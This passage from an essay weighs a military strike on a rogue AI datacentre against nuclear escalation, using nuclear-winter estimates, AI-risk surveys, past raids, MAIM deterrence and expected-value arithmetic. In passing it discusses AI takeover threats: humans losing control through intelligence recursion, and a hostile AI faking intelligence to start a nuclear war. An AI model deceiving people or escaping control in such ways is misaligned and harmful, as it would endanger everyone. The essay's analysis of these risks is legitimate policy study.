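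Five billion deaths is fifty times the toll in the earlier illustration, but the figure comes from a severe scenario and a pessimistic model that leaves out most of what farmers would do to adapt, such as switching to hardier crops. The biggest uncertainty is the amount of soot. Two research teams' estimates of the soot that each kiloton of explosive power would put into the upper atmosphere differ by a factor of about seventy, and if the lower estimate is right, a global famine is much less likely. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 review by the US National Academies, found large gaps in knowledge at each step from detonation to fire, smoke, climate and food. The coalition therefore can't rule out billions of deaths, but it shouldn't treat them as the expected result of every exchange.

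Very few estimates suggest that nuclear war would kill everyone. One especially low calculation puts the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion. It multiplies a 1.3 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war, a 4.2 per cent chance that the world would then have too little food, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would end in extinction, which gives about one in two billion. The analyst then averaged that figure with a much lower one, derived from the death tolls of past wars, which reduced the result almost a hundredfold.

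The least reliable figure in this estimate is the one in a million. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which reflects ordinary conditions rather than a global famine. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that the risk of extinction after the worst soot scenario was between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. With the higher of his figures, and without the averaging, the yearly risk is about one in 18 million, which is ten thousand times the original answer but still tiny. Some countries would continue to produce food, and humanity would go extinct only if no group of survivors anywhere recovered. A collapse of civilisation that permanently damaged humanity's prospects is harder to rule out, and these calculations barely address it. On the available evidence, nuclear war could kill billions of people but very probably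 not everyone.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

The best-known figures on AI risk come from surveys of researchers by AI Impacts. According to its methods *FAQ*, the group writes individually to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI publications. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. Asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", half gave 5 per cent or more. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18 per cent. The question drew 1,489 answers, and only about a tenth of those invited responded to the survey.

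The people who answered may be more worried than those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts hid the topic in its invitations and paid respondents to limit this kind of bias, but neither step helps when someone like Dietterich declines after reading the questions. Still, even if everyone who didn't respond to the later survey thought the risk was zero, the average across all those invited would be nearly 2 per cent. The survey can't show whether AI researchers know much about the risk, since being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world.

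The wording also covers "disempowerment", which includes a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens. So a coalition that claims to be saving eight billion lives can't count the whole 10 per cent as the risk of extinction.

Forecasting panels define their outcomes more tightly and mostly give lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put this at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5 and 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the same panel's estimate without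 either assumption at 2 per cent by 2050. Extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, so these figures are upper limits on the experts' estimates of extinction by the same dates.

Williams and colleagues summarise a 2022 tournament in which the median nuclear specialist gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. Those estimates are close to the 2 to 10 per cent that the 2026 panel gave for AI. The comparison is rough, because the panels were different and there were only twelve nuclear specialists, but forecasters treat both dangers as real for deaths on this scale. The dangers differ in what could happen beyond that scale, since an AI system that could kill a tenth of humanity might well be able to kill the rest.

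Experts and superforecasters disagree much more about extinction by AI than about nuclear war. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the same tournament, which brought together 169 forecasters for four months and rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a partly machine-written page, the median expert still put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent at the end of the tournament, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a later exercise with 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. The worried experts gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

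Superforecasters' low figures deserve to be taken seriously because they have the better record on elections and wars, but they have underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that in the 2022 tournament they gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to advances in AI that later happened, while the specialists gave 24.6 per cent. Their view of extinction could still be right, because fast progress can have a safe outcome. But the 2026 panel thought rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, so a sceptic whose low figure depends on slow progress should have raised it by now.

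Some individual estimates are higher. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that extinction is the most likely outcome. Sceptics dispute the mechanism as well as the odds. Soares imagines an AI synthesising its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replies that biological work depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that one mistake ruins the result. A defender of the high estimates can answer that nobody can predict the route a much smarter opponent would take. That is a fair reply, but it means the estimates rest on a general argument rather than on an undisputed mechanism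 like that of a nuclear warhead.

Asking AI systems for their opinion adds little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, given the survey question, had a median answer of 10 per cent, with far less spread than among human experts. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are not 241 independent estimates.

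Estimates of AI risk can also mislead because some include disasters much smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack could therefore count, but the chance of one could not justify a government in risking nuclear war.

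Even the best of these surveys doesn't estimate the prior risk in the datacentre case. Respondents were picturing the world as it is, with many companies racing one another. In the datacentre case, a coalition has already stopped most of them, and the prior risk is the danger that remains if this owner carries on. That could be much lower than 10 per cent, because there is less of a race, or higher, because the one developer still going has already ignored warnings.

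### Can such figures guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these AI estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but extinction by AI has none. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, which works for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third is to use the forecaster's own judgement, which they regard as a guess that looks like a measurement once someone writes it as a number.

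A good track record would normally be a reason to trust such judgement, but the usual scoring rules barely test it on rare events. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, the penalty for an event that doesn't happen is the square of the probability the forecaster gave it. Someone who says 1 per cent loses 0.0001 points, and someone who says 0.01 per cent loses almost nothing. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

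Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example of such a limit is a ban on openly released AI models. If a guess about the risk of extinction from AI can't justify that ban, it is hard to see how it could justify bombing another country.

One reply is that the alternative to numbers is usually vaguer and no better founded. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at 30 per cent and told Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favourable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people to account for their predictions about AI. This works for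 predictions about the steps leading to extinction, but not for extinction itself. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) discusses a new set of automated forecasts of AI disasters of many sizes. The forecasts of small disasters can be checked, and we may learn something from them about the large ones. We may learn very little, though, if superintelligence is as different from present systems as Yudkowsky believes.

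The stronger reply is that doubts about a 10 per cent estimate are not evidence that the risk is zero. The same doubts apply to an estimate of 0.01 per cent, so a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. This argument supports modest precautions much more than it supports an airstrike.

A critic of the airstrike who uses Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to dismiss the danger from AI as unquantifiable can't then rely on a firm figure for the danger of nuclear war. They limit their complaint to AI and regard forecasting in general as useful, and war certainly has more precedent than extinction. But the precedents for escalation between nuclear powers are a handful of crises, and there is no reliable theory of it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, an estimate of the probability that the owner retaliates is only slightly better founded than an estimate of the probability that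 its AI kills everyone.

Based on the available figures, neither risk is small enough to ignore. But the figures aren't enough to determine whether a strike meets a threshold of 0.06 or even 1.25 percentage points, and it is also unknown how much of the AI risk the strike would remove.

### The estimates side by side

| Quantity | Range | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million nuclear deaths before 2045 | 1% (superforecasters) to 5% (specialists) | Williams and colleagues | Judgement |
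| The same, per year | About 0.05% to 0.25% | Arithmetic from Williams and colleagues | Judgement, assuming a constant risk |
| The same before 2045, if Russia and NATO fight | About 3% to 15% | Arithmetic from Williams and colleagues | Judgement |
| All-out nuclear war after a clash with 25 deaths | Up to twenty orders of magnitude between participants | Carnegie Endowment | Judgement, multiplied over several steps |
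| War over Cuba in 1962 | One in three to even | Kennedy, as Sorensen reported | One leader's judgement |
| Nuclear exchange after a strike on a datacentre | No direct estimate | None | A few loose precedents |
| Famine deaths after a large nuclear war | More than 2 billion to more than 5 billion, possibly far fewer | Xia and colleagues | Models, with the amount of soot in dispute |
| Extinction through nuclear war, per year | Six in a trillion to about one in 18 million | The low calculation, and the same with Oman's guess | Models and judgement |
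| AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid progress) | Forecasting Research Institute | Judgement |
| Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters) to 3% (experts) | Longterm Wiki | Judgement |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics) to 20% (worried experts) | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | Judgement, from people chosen because they disagreed |
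| Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, no date | Median 5% (2023) to 10% (2024) | Scientific American and SMARTmania | Judgement, with low response rates |

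## How far would a strike, or the threat of one, reduce the risk from AI?

The benefit that counts toward proportionality is only the amount by which a strike reduces the risk of extinction. If p is the risk without a strike and r is the share of that risk the strike removes, the reduction is p × r. Public argument about AI is mostly about p, but even someone who is nearly certain of extinction has a weak case for a strike if r is close to zero.

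Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 10 per cent, that this owner accounts for four-fifths of it, and that losing the datacentre delays the owner long enough to remove a fifth of the danger it poses. Then r is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, and the strike reduces the risk by 1.6 percentage points. If the strike also makes the owner hurry and neglect precautions, so that the remaining danger from its work grows by a quarter, the gain disappears, because the owner then poses as much danger as it did before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If the owner reacts slightly worse than that, r is negative and the strike has made extinction more likely.

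### What one raid would remove

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2023, many companies were running large clusters, and bombing any one of them would have reduced the danger very little. Under a working moratorium, the owner's datacentre might be the only large one outside supervision, so it would account for much more of the risk. Even then, a strike would destroy only buildings and chips. The engineers would keep their knowledge, and copies of their trained systems may remain on computers elsewhere.

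How long the delay lasts depends mainly on how soon the defender can get new chips. A quantitative model of strikes on the American and Chinese AI industries suggests that a single wave of attacks on datacentres achieves little. Each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's, so a country that loses 90 per cent of its capacity and keeps building soon makes up most of the loss. Bombing the few factories that make and package advanced chips can cause a much longer delay, with the longest in the model nearly ten times the longest from attacking datacentres. But it works best early, before the defender has installed the chips it needs and before anyone has much evidence that the danger is real. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, no strategy in the model delays it by more than three years, even when the attacker goes on destroying most of the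 new capacity every month.

A government can also hand its surviving chips to its leading developer. In the model, this nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on datacentres and chip factories. After a weaker attack on the chip supply alone, the leading developer could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

The datacentre case differs from this model in the coalition's favour. The model assumes that there is no moratorium and that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever rebuilding costs. If the coalition tracks every chip, as the draft treaty requires, a state with no chip factories of its own might need many years to replace what it lost. A state that makes its own chips would be much closer to the model's defender. The coalition would then have to accept a short delay or escalate from a raid to a war by bombing several dozen sites.

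A delay lowers the probability of extinction only if researchers use it to learn how to make AI safe, or diplomats use it to bring the datacentre's owner into the treaty. Otherwise, the strike gives everyone a few more years of life, which is worth something, but extinction is as likely as before. A strike also makes the diplomacy harder, because a government that has just lost a datacentre to foreign bombs has less reason to let foreign inspectors into the next one.

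The owner of a destroyed datacentre would probably make the next one harder to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the datacentres used for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat for a state to bury them easily. That is less of an obstacle for a government that can spread the work over many smaller sites, and better algorithms will make smaller sites more useful. Secrecy would also make the work less safe, because scientists in a hidden military programme would have few outsiders to check what they did, and their superiors would want systems powerful enough to prevent another strike.

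### What happened after earlier raids

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied new evidence on Iraq's programme and in 2011 reached a more mixed verdict on the raid than supporters of preventive force, who had for years treated it as a clear success. She concluded that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade after the raid, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it stopped the programme.

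A strike might slow the datacentre's owner by leaving it with fewer chips, much as the raid left Iraq with a slower route to a bomb. But Iraq also seems to have wanted a bomb much more after the raid than before it. The datacentre's owner has already defied sanctions and threatened nuclear war, so a strike may not make it much more determined, though it could still make it less cautious.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. American intelligence agencies initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Even with some of the best intelligence services in the world, the two governments could not say precisely what they had achieved. A coalition that bombed a datacentre would know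 even less about the effect on the owner's AI research, because there is no stock of material to look for and algorithms can be stored on a memory stick.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time across the country. The first raids, whatever delay they caused, had not settled the dispute for even a year. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran replied by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at targets in neighbouring states. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and cutting the power. Another drone apparently landed near a third datacentre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

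These were the first military attacks on large commercial datacentres, and they leave little doubt that such buildings are easy to damage, since the Shahed 136 drones that hit them are slow and cheap. But damaging one site may do little to disrupt the work it supports. Just Security points out that an attacker gains little by hitting one of several centres that store the same military data. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) adds that cloud companies can reroute work between locations, and that outsiders can't easily tell what a site is processing at a given moment. Meanwhile, the strikes disrupted banking, payments, transport and food deliveries.

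A large training run is harder to move than a bank's website because it needs thousands of closely connected chips. The coalition could therefore expect to interrupt a run by destroying the datacentre, though the owner could resume from a saved copy if it had enough chips elsewhere. Bombing a datacentre before it opens would spare civilians the kind of disruption that people in the Gulf suffered, because it serves no customers yet. But the earlier the coalition strikes, the less it knows about what the owner will use the datacentre for.

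None of the countries bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons, which affects how much a raid can achieve as well as how dangerous it is. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran again when the first delay ran out. Against a nuclear-armed state, each further raid would risk escalation again, so the coalition might have to accept the delay from a single raid. Iran's reply also suggests that the owner might bomb the coalition's own datacentres without launching a nuclear weapon, and each side would then have to decide how to answer the other's last attack.

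### Would a declared threat do better?

A threat could achieve more than a raid, because if the owner backs down before building anything, the coalition removes the whole danger from that datacentre without a war. Yudkowsky wanted the threat announced early because he thought that unclear commitments cause wars by miscalculation and that a clear threat may never need to be carried out.

Critics of his article doubted that a nuclear power would ever back down. Suppose China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research within six months, and threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's datacentres if it refused. One critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 per cent. Officials in Washington would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and then from others. They would be more likely to hide the datacentres and speed up AI research,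 at the expense of safety, in search of a defence against nuclear weapons. China would then have to choose between backing down and bombing. On this account, the threat raises the risk of nuclear war and either leaves the risk from AI unchanged or increases it.

Defenders of the article replied that the example leaves out the treaty. They imagine a world where most states already agree that large clusters are too dangerous to allow. These states would ask the holdout to stop, then negotiate, then impose sanctions, and bomb only if all of that failed. They would want only to stop the training run, so giving in shouldn't encourage further demands. One defender compared this to the law against murder, which police will ultimately enforce by shooting a suspect who resists them.

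The treaty does make a difference, because a government can more easily accept a rule that binds everyone than an order from its main rival, and a limited demand more easily than an open-ended one. But the comparison with the police fails in the most important respect, because police officers rarely face a suspect who can destroy the city. The critic replied by imagining two treaties that are identical except that one allows strikes on nuclear-armed states. Their results differ only if such a state builds a large cluster anyway, and by then the threat has failed to deter it.

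That is the situation in the datacentre case, where the owner has heard the threat and is finishing the building anyway. The coalition can no longer count this owner's restraint as a benefit. The only deterrent effect left is on later builders, who will watch whether the coalition carries out its threat. If it strikes and nothing terrible follows, the next builder may well give up, but if the strike leads to a nuclear exchange, the survivors may conclude that no government will dare to enforce the treaty again.

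The critic allowed one exception. If an AI trained on a modest-sized cluster had already killed millions of people, both sides would think of large clusters as weapons, and the threat might work. This is plausible, although after such a disaster many governments would stop building clusters even without a threat.

The critics also argue that p should be lower in a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI than surveys about today's world suggest. Such a world could spend billions or even trillions on making AI safe, employ its best scientists on the problem, and cut a holdout off from chips and the internet, which would leave less risk for a strike to remove. The datacentre case assumes that sanctions have failed, but not that safety research has. Defenders can answer that one reckless holdout may ignore everything the researchers have learned.

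False intelligence could lead a coalition to go to war over a cluster that does not exist, just as the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Critics of the TIME article thought that an AI hostile to humanity might even fake the evidence to start a nuclear war. Defenders found this far-fetched, because an AI able to outwit all of humanity and keep itself running afterwards would hardly need such a plan, and a nuclear war would do it great harm too.

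They are probably right about the scheming AI, but ordinary mistakes about the target are enough to weaken the case for a strike. If there is a one-in-four chance that the building is harmless, the expected risk reduction falls by a quarter, while the escalation risk stays the same. Such mistakes are more likely with a datacentre than with a reactor because, as Buzatu observes, outsiders can't see what a datacentre is doing.

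Some replies in the same debate are more about the morality of the threat than its effect. The critic thought it wrong to bomb a small country such as Uganda for training an AI to find a cure for a local disease. A defender answered that if informed people agree on a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the Ugandan project is like playing Russian roulette with other people's heads, which no society permits. This answer has some force if the project itself carries the 10 per cent risk. If the figure covers all AI development over many decades, one medical project accounts for a tiny fraction of the risk, and bombing it would reduce the risk only by that fraction.

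### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a treaty that nobody has signed. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without one, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this scheme, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But under MAIM, rivals disable the project before it succeeds, without waiting for an attack.

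Rivals would escalate the sabotage in steps, starting with covert interference, such as degrading a training run, and keeping airstrikes on datacentres for the last steps. Hendrycks and Khoja say the early, milder attacks would serve as warnings that a state had crossed a line. Their main trigger for sabotage is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They think this is the most plausible way for one state to become dominant, and a plausible way for humans to lose control of AI.

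The best-known objection is that sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its AI programme loses essentially as much as one whose rivals destroy it. If the owner stops, it has no superintelligence. If it continues and the coalition bombs the datacentre, it still has none and has also lost a building. If it continues and the coalition hesitates, it may gain enormous power. An owner that thinks this way will continue. The most advanced datacentres cost billions of dollars, but that is a small sum compared with what the owner expects to gain. To deter it, the coalition would have to threaten something much worse than sabotage, which would increase the risk of escalation.

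David Abecassis makes a similar objection, although he helped to write the draft treaty that provides for "Protective Actions". He also doubts that rivals would have time to react, because a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They concede that a state might press on regardless, but argue that the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend money on protecting its datacentres instead of on research. They add that if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous methods, developers would have a reason to choose safer ones.

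This last point is a good one, because it offers a way to cut the risk without stopping anybody. But it requires rivals to know which methods a developer is using and to leave alone those who use safer ones. A coalition that bombs every datacentre above a certain size gives owners no incentive to choose safer methods, since it treats careful and reckless projects alike. For this purpose, MAIM's lower steps, together with inspections, look more useful than an airstrike on an unfinished datacentre.

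Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examine the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they doubt that rivals could reliably identify a saboteur or retaliate, and they question whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pre-emption works even if nobody knows who carried it out, and that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. But an attacker could stay anonymous much more easily after a cyberattack than after an airstrike. The owner of a bombed datacentre would have few suspects, and the coalition in the datacentre case has already announced its intentions.

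Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's continuing efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, three months after the first raids and five months before a war that spread across the Gulf. They could fairly say that MAIM's escalation ladder and constant communication are meant to prevent such a war, and that an unregulated race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack one another anyway.

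### When would states attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, examine when a state would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the later version, in which the decision depends on four variables: the kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects, how well the available preventive measures would work, their costs, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military superiority, and expect the first state to develop it to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind have time to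 catch up and less reason to fight.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result. They study states that fear a rival's power, whereas the coalition fears the AI itself, so the first and last variables fit the datacentre case poorly. The middle two, effectiveness and cost, are close to the factors weighed in judging proportionality. A government can misjudge both and attack when the real benefit is small.

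Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that informing leaders about powerful AI could make war more likely, because leaders who don't believe in it won't attack anyone over it. An owner that comes to share the coalition's view of how powerful AI will be, but not its view of the danger, also has a strong reason to rebuild after a raid.

RAND suggests making AI infrastructure harder to destroy by using dispersed, hardened and redundant datacentres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. MAIM's supporters recommend almost the opposite. They want states to avoid hardening their datacentres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, so that every project stays vulnerable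 to sabotage. Hardening gives governments less reason to launch a raid, but it also makes a dangerous project harder to stop. Someone who fears war more than AI will therefore favour it, while someone with Yudkowsky's view of AI will oppose it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint would lower the risk from AI only if the datacentre's owner practised it too, and in the datacentre case the owner has refused.

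The finding about monopolies is relevant to how the owner would interpret a raid. If the coalition's members still have leading AI companies, the owner will suspect that they are protecting their lead, and it will rebuild to defend itself. The coalition could reduce that suspicion by first shutting down its own large clusters and letting the owner's inspectors verify the shutdown.

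## What does an expected-value comparison yield?

Suppose the coalition has estimated how much a raid would lower the risk of extinction. It still has to weigh that reduction against the nuclear war the raid might start. Expected value lets it express both in one unit, starting with the deaths of people now alive.

### The condition and a worked case

The risk reduction is p × r, the prior risk times the share of it that the strike removes. If A is the loss in extinction, the strike saves p × r × A in expectation. It also has costs. With probability q it leads to a nuclear exchange, which causes a loss N, and in every case it does some certain harm C, such as killing the night shift at the datacentre. The strike has the better expected value if

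p × r × A > q × N + C

The following numbers for the datacentre case are invented. Extinction kills all 8 billion people alive, so A is 8 billion deaths. A nuclear exchange kills 2 billion, which is close to the famine estimate for a war between India and Pakistan and far above the 100 million in the earlier illustration. The escalation risk is 20 per cent. C can be ignored, because 25 deaths from a raid are negligible in a sum in the hundreds of millions.

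On these numbers, the expected death toll from the exchange is 400 million (20 per cent of 2 billion). The strike must cut the probability of extinction by 5 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation, since 5 per cent of 8 billion is also 400 million.

If p is 10 per cent, the median in the latest survey of AI researchers, and the raid removes a twentieth of the danger (r = 5 per cent), the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points. That saves 40 million lives in expectation, a tenth of the number needed to break even. If p is close to 100 per cent, as Yudkowsky believes, the same raid cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points and just breaks even. At a p of 10 per cent, the raid would have to remove half the danger to break even.

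The threshold is proportional to the escalation risk. If that risk is 1 per cent instead of 20, the strike needs to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.25 percentage points, and the raid that failed the test at 20 per cent passes. Two advisers who disagree only about the owner's likely response could therefore reach opposite verdicts. At McMahan's ratio of twenty lives saved for each life lost, the original threshold rises from 5 points to 100, which only a strike that turned certain extinction into certain survival would meet.

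An expected-value comparison counts a one-in-five chance of 2 billion deaths as 400 million deaths. An example from Douglas Lackey's *Immoral Risks* (1985) helps test whether this is reasonable. A sadistic dictator offers a group of a hundred people two options: he executes one of them, chosen at random, or he holds a draw with a 1 per cent chance that he executes them all. Each person faces a 1 per cent risk of death either way, so prudence gives them little reason to prefer one option to the other. The example works less well if the hundred are the only people in the world, because the second option then also risks everything that would have come after them.

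### Disarmament and asteroids

Lackey had already applied the method to nuclear weapons in a 1982 article comparing American nuclear deterrence with unilateral American disarmament. Deterrence might fail and lead to a two-sided war, while disarmament might invite a one-sided attack. He argued that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives are what mainly counts, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack under disarmament. Lackey didn't believe that it was, and he concluded that deterrence failed by utilitarian standards, which judge a policy by its total consequences.

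He reached this verdict without estimating either probability, because he only needed to judge their ratio. The coalition can do the same. Extinction would kill four times as many people as the nuclear exchange, so the strike fails the comparison if the escalation risk is more than four times the risk reduction. In the worked case, the escalation risk is forty times the risk reduction (20 percentage points against 0.5), so fairly large errors in either number would not change the verdict.

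But the ratio of deaths is open to dispute. If the exchange would kill 100 million people, extinction is eighty times as bad and the same strike passes the comparison. Lackey's figure of fifteen was disputable too, and he acknowledges that many people also worry about harms other than deaths, such as nuclear blackmail of a disarmed America.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), McMahan also argued for disarmament, by comparing nuclear war with Soviet domination. His rule prefers a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction. McMahan treated nuclear war as the worse outcome, but in the datacentre case it is the less bad one. The strike raises the probability of nuclear war by 20 percentage points and lowers that of extinction by 0.5,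 so it fails his proviso by a wide margin. He does allow that the worse one outcome is relative to the other, the larger the increase in the probability of the less bad one we should accept. If we put a number on how much worse it is, his rule becomes the expected-value formula.

McMahan was answering the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who had defended deterrence with a different rule. Kavka held that when a chooser can rank the probabilities of two disasters but not measure them, the rational choice is the one most likely to avoid both. The strike does very badly by that rule if p is 10 per cent, because it raises the chance of at least one disaster from 10 per cent to about 28 per cent. If extinction is otherwise certain, the strike passes, because it raises the chance of escaping both disasters from zero to 4 per cent.

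Planetary defence offers a closer parallel to the coalition's problem. A nuclear explosive could deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but a programme to keep such explosives ready might make nuclear war more likely. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Seth Baum (2019) tried to work out whether the programme would lower total risk. He first asked what nuclear explosives would add to the other ways of deflecting an asteroid, and found that the explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions. The coalition likewise has to ask what war would add to chip controls and sabotage.

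Baum could not say whether the programme would raise or lower the risk of war. Keeping nuclear weapons for asteroids might obstruct disarmament, but it is disputed whether nuclear weapons make the world more or less dangerous. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, he judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk. A follow-up, *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions*, also suggests that total risk may rise but finds the effect hard to assess.

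This is discouraging for the coalition, which has poor figures for both sides of its comparison. Baum had good figures for one side of his, because asteroid impacts are perhaps the best quantified of all global catastrophic risks. But the coalition knows the direction of each effect better than he did. Bombing a nuclear power that has threatened to retaliate makes nuclear war more likely, whatever one thinks about deterrence in general.

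### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts some deaths twice. Suppose again that p is close to 100 per cent and the strike removes a twentieth of it. In 95 cases out of 100, AI later kills everyone anyway, and the formula counts people who died earlier in a nuclear exchange among AI's victims too. If each person is counted once, the expected toll is 8 billion without the strike and 7.62 billion with it (7.6 billion from AI, plus 20 million from exchanges in the cases where humanity escapes AI). The strike then saves an expected 380 million lives instead of breaking even.

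That correction makes little difference when p is 10 per cent, and the strike still fails the comparison by a wide margin. The correction also leaves out how long people would have lived. If AI would have killed everyone in 2050, someone who starves after a nuclear war in 2030 loses twenty years of life.

Leaving the datacentre alone may carry a nuclear risk too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an AI arms race between two nuclear states would make a nuclear first strike more likely if the race became uncontrolled and military. Only the nuclear risk that the raid adds belongs in q. If restraint carried a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange, q would be 15 per cent and the threshold would fall from 5 points to 3.75.

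A nuclear war would also delay AI. It might destroy chip factories and power grids, and survivors would need electricity for more urgent things than training AI. Suppose a nuclear exchange would halve the danger from AI that remained after the raid. With a p of 10 per cent, this adds about one percentage point to the risk reduction, which is still not enough to justify the strike. With a p near 100 per cent, it adds more than nine points, and the strike passes easily because it might lead to nuclear war.

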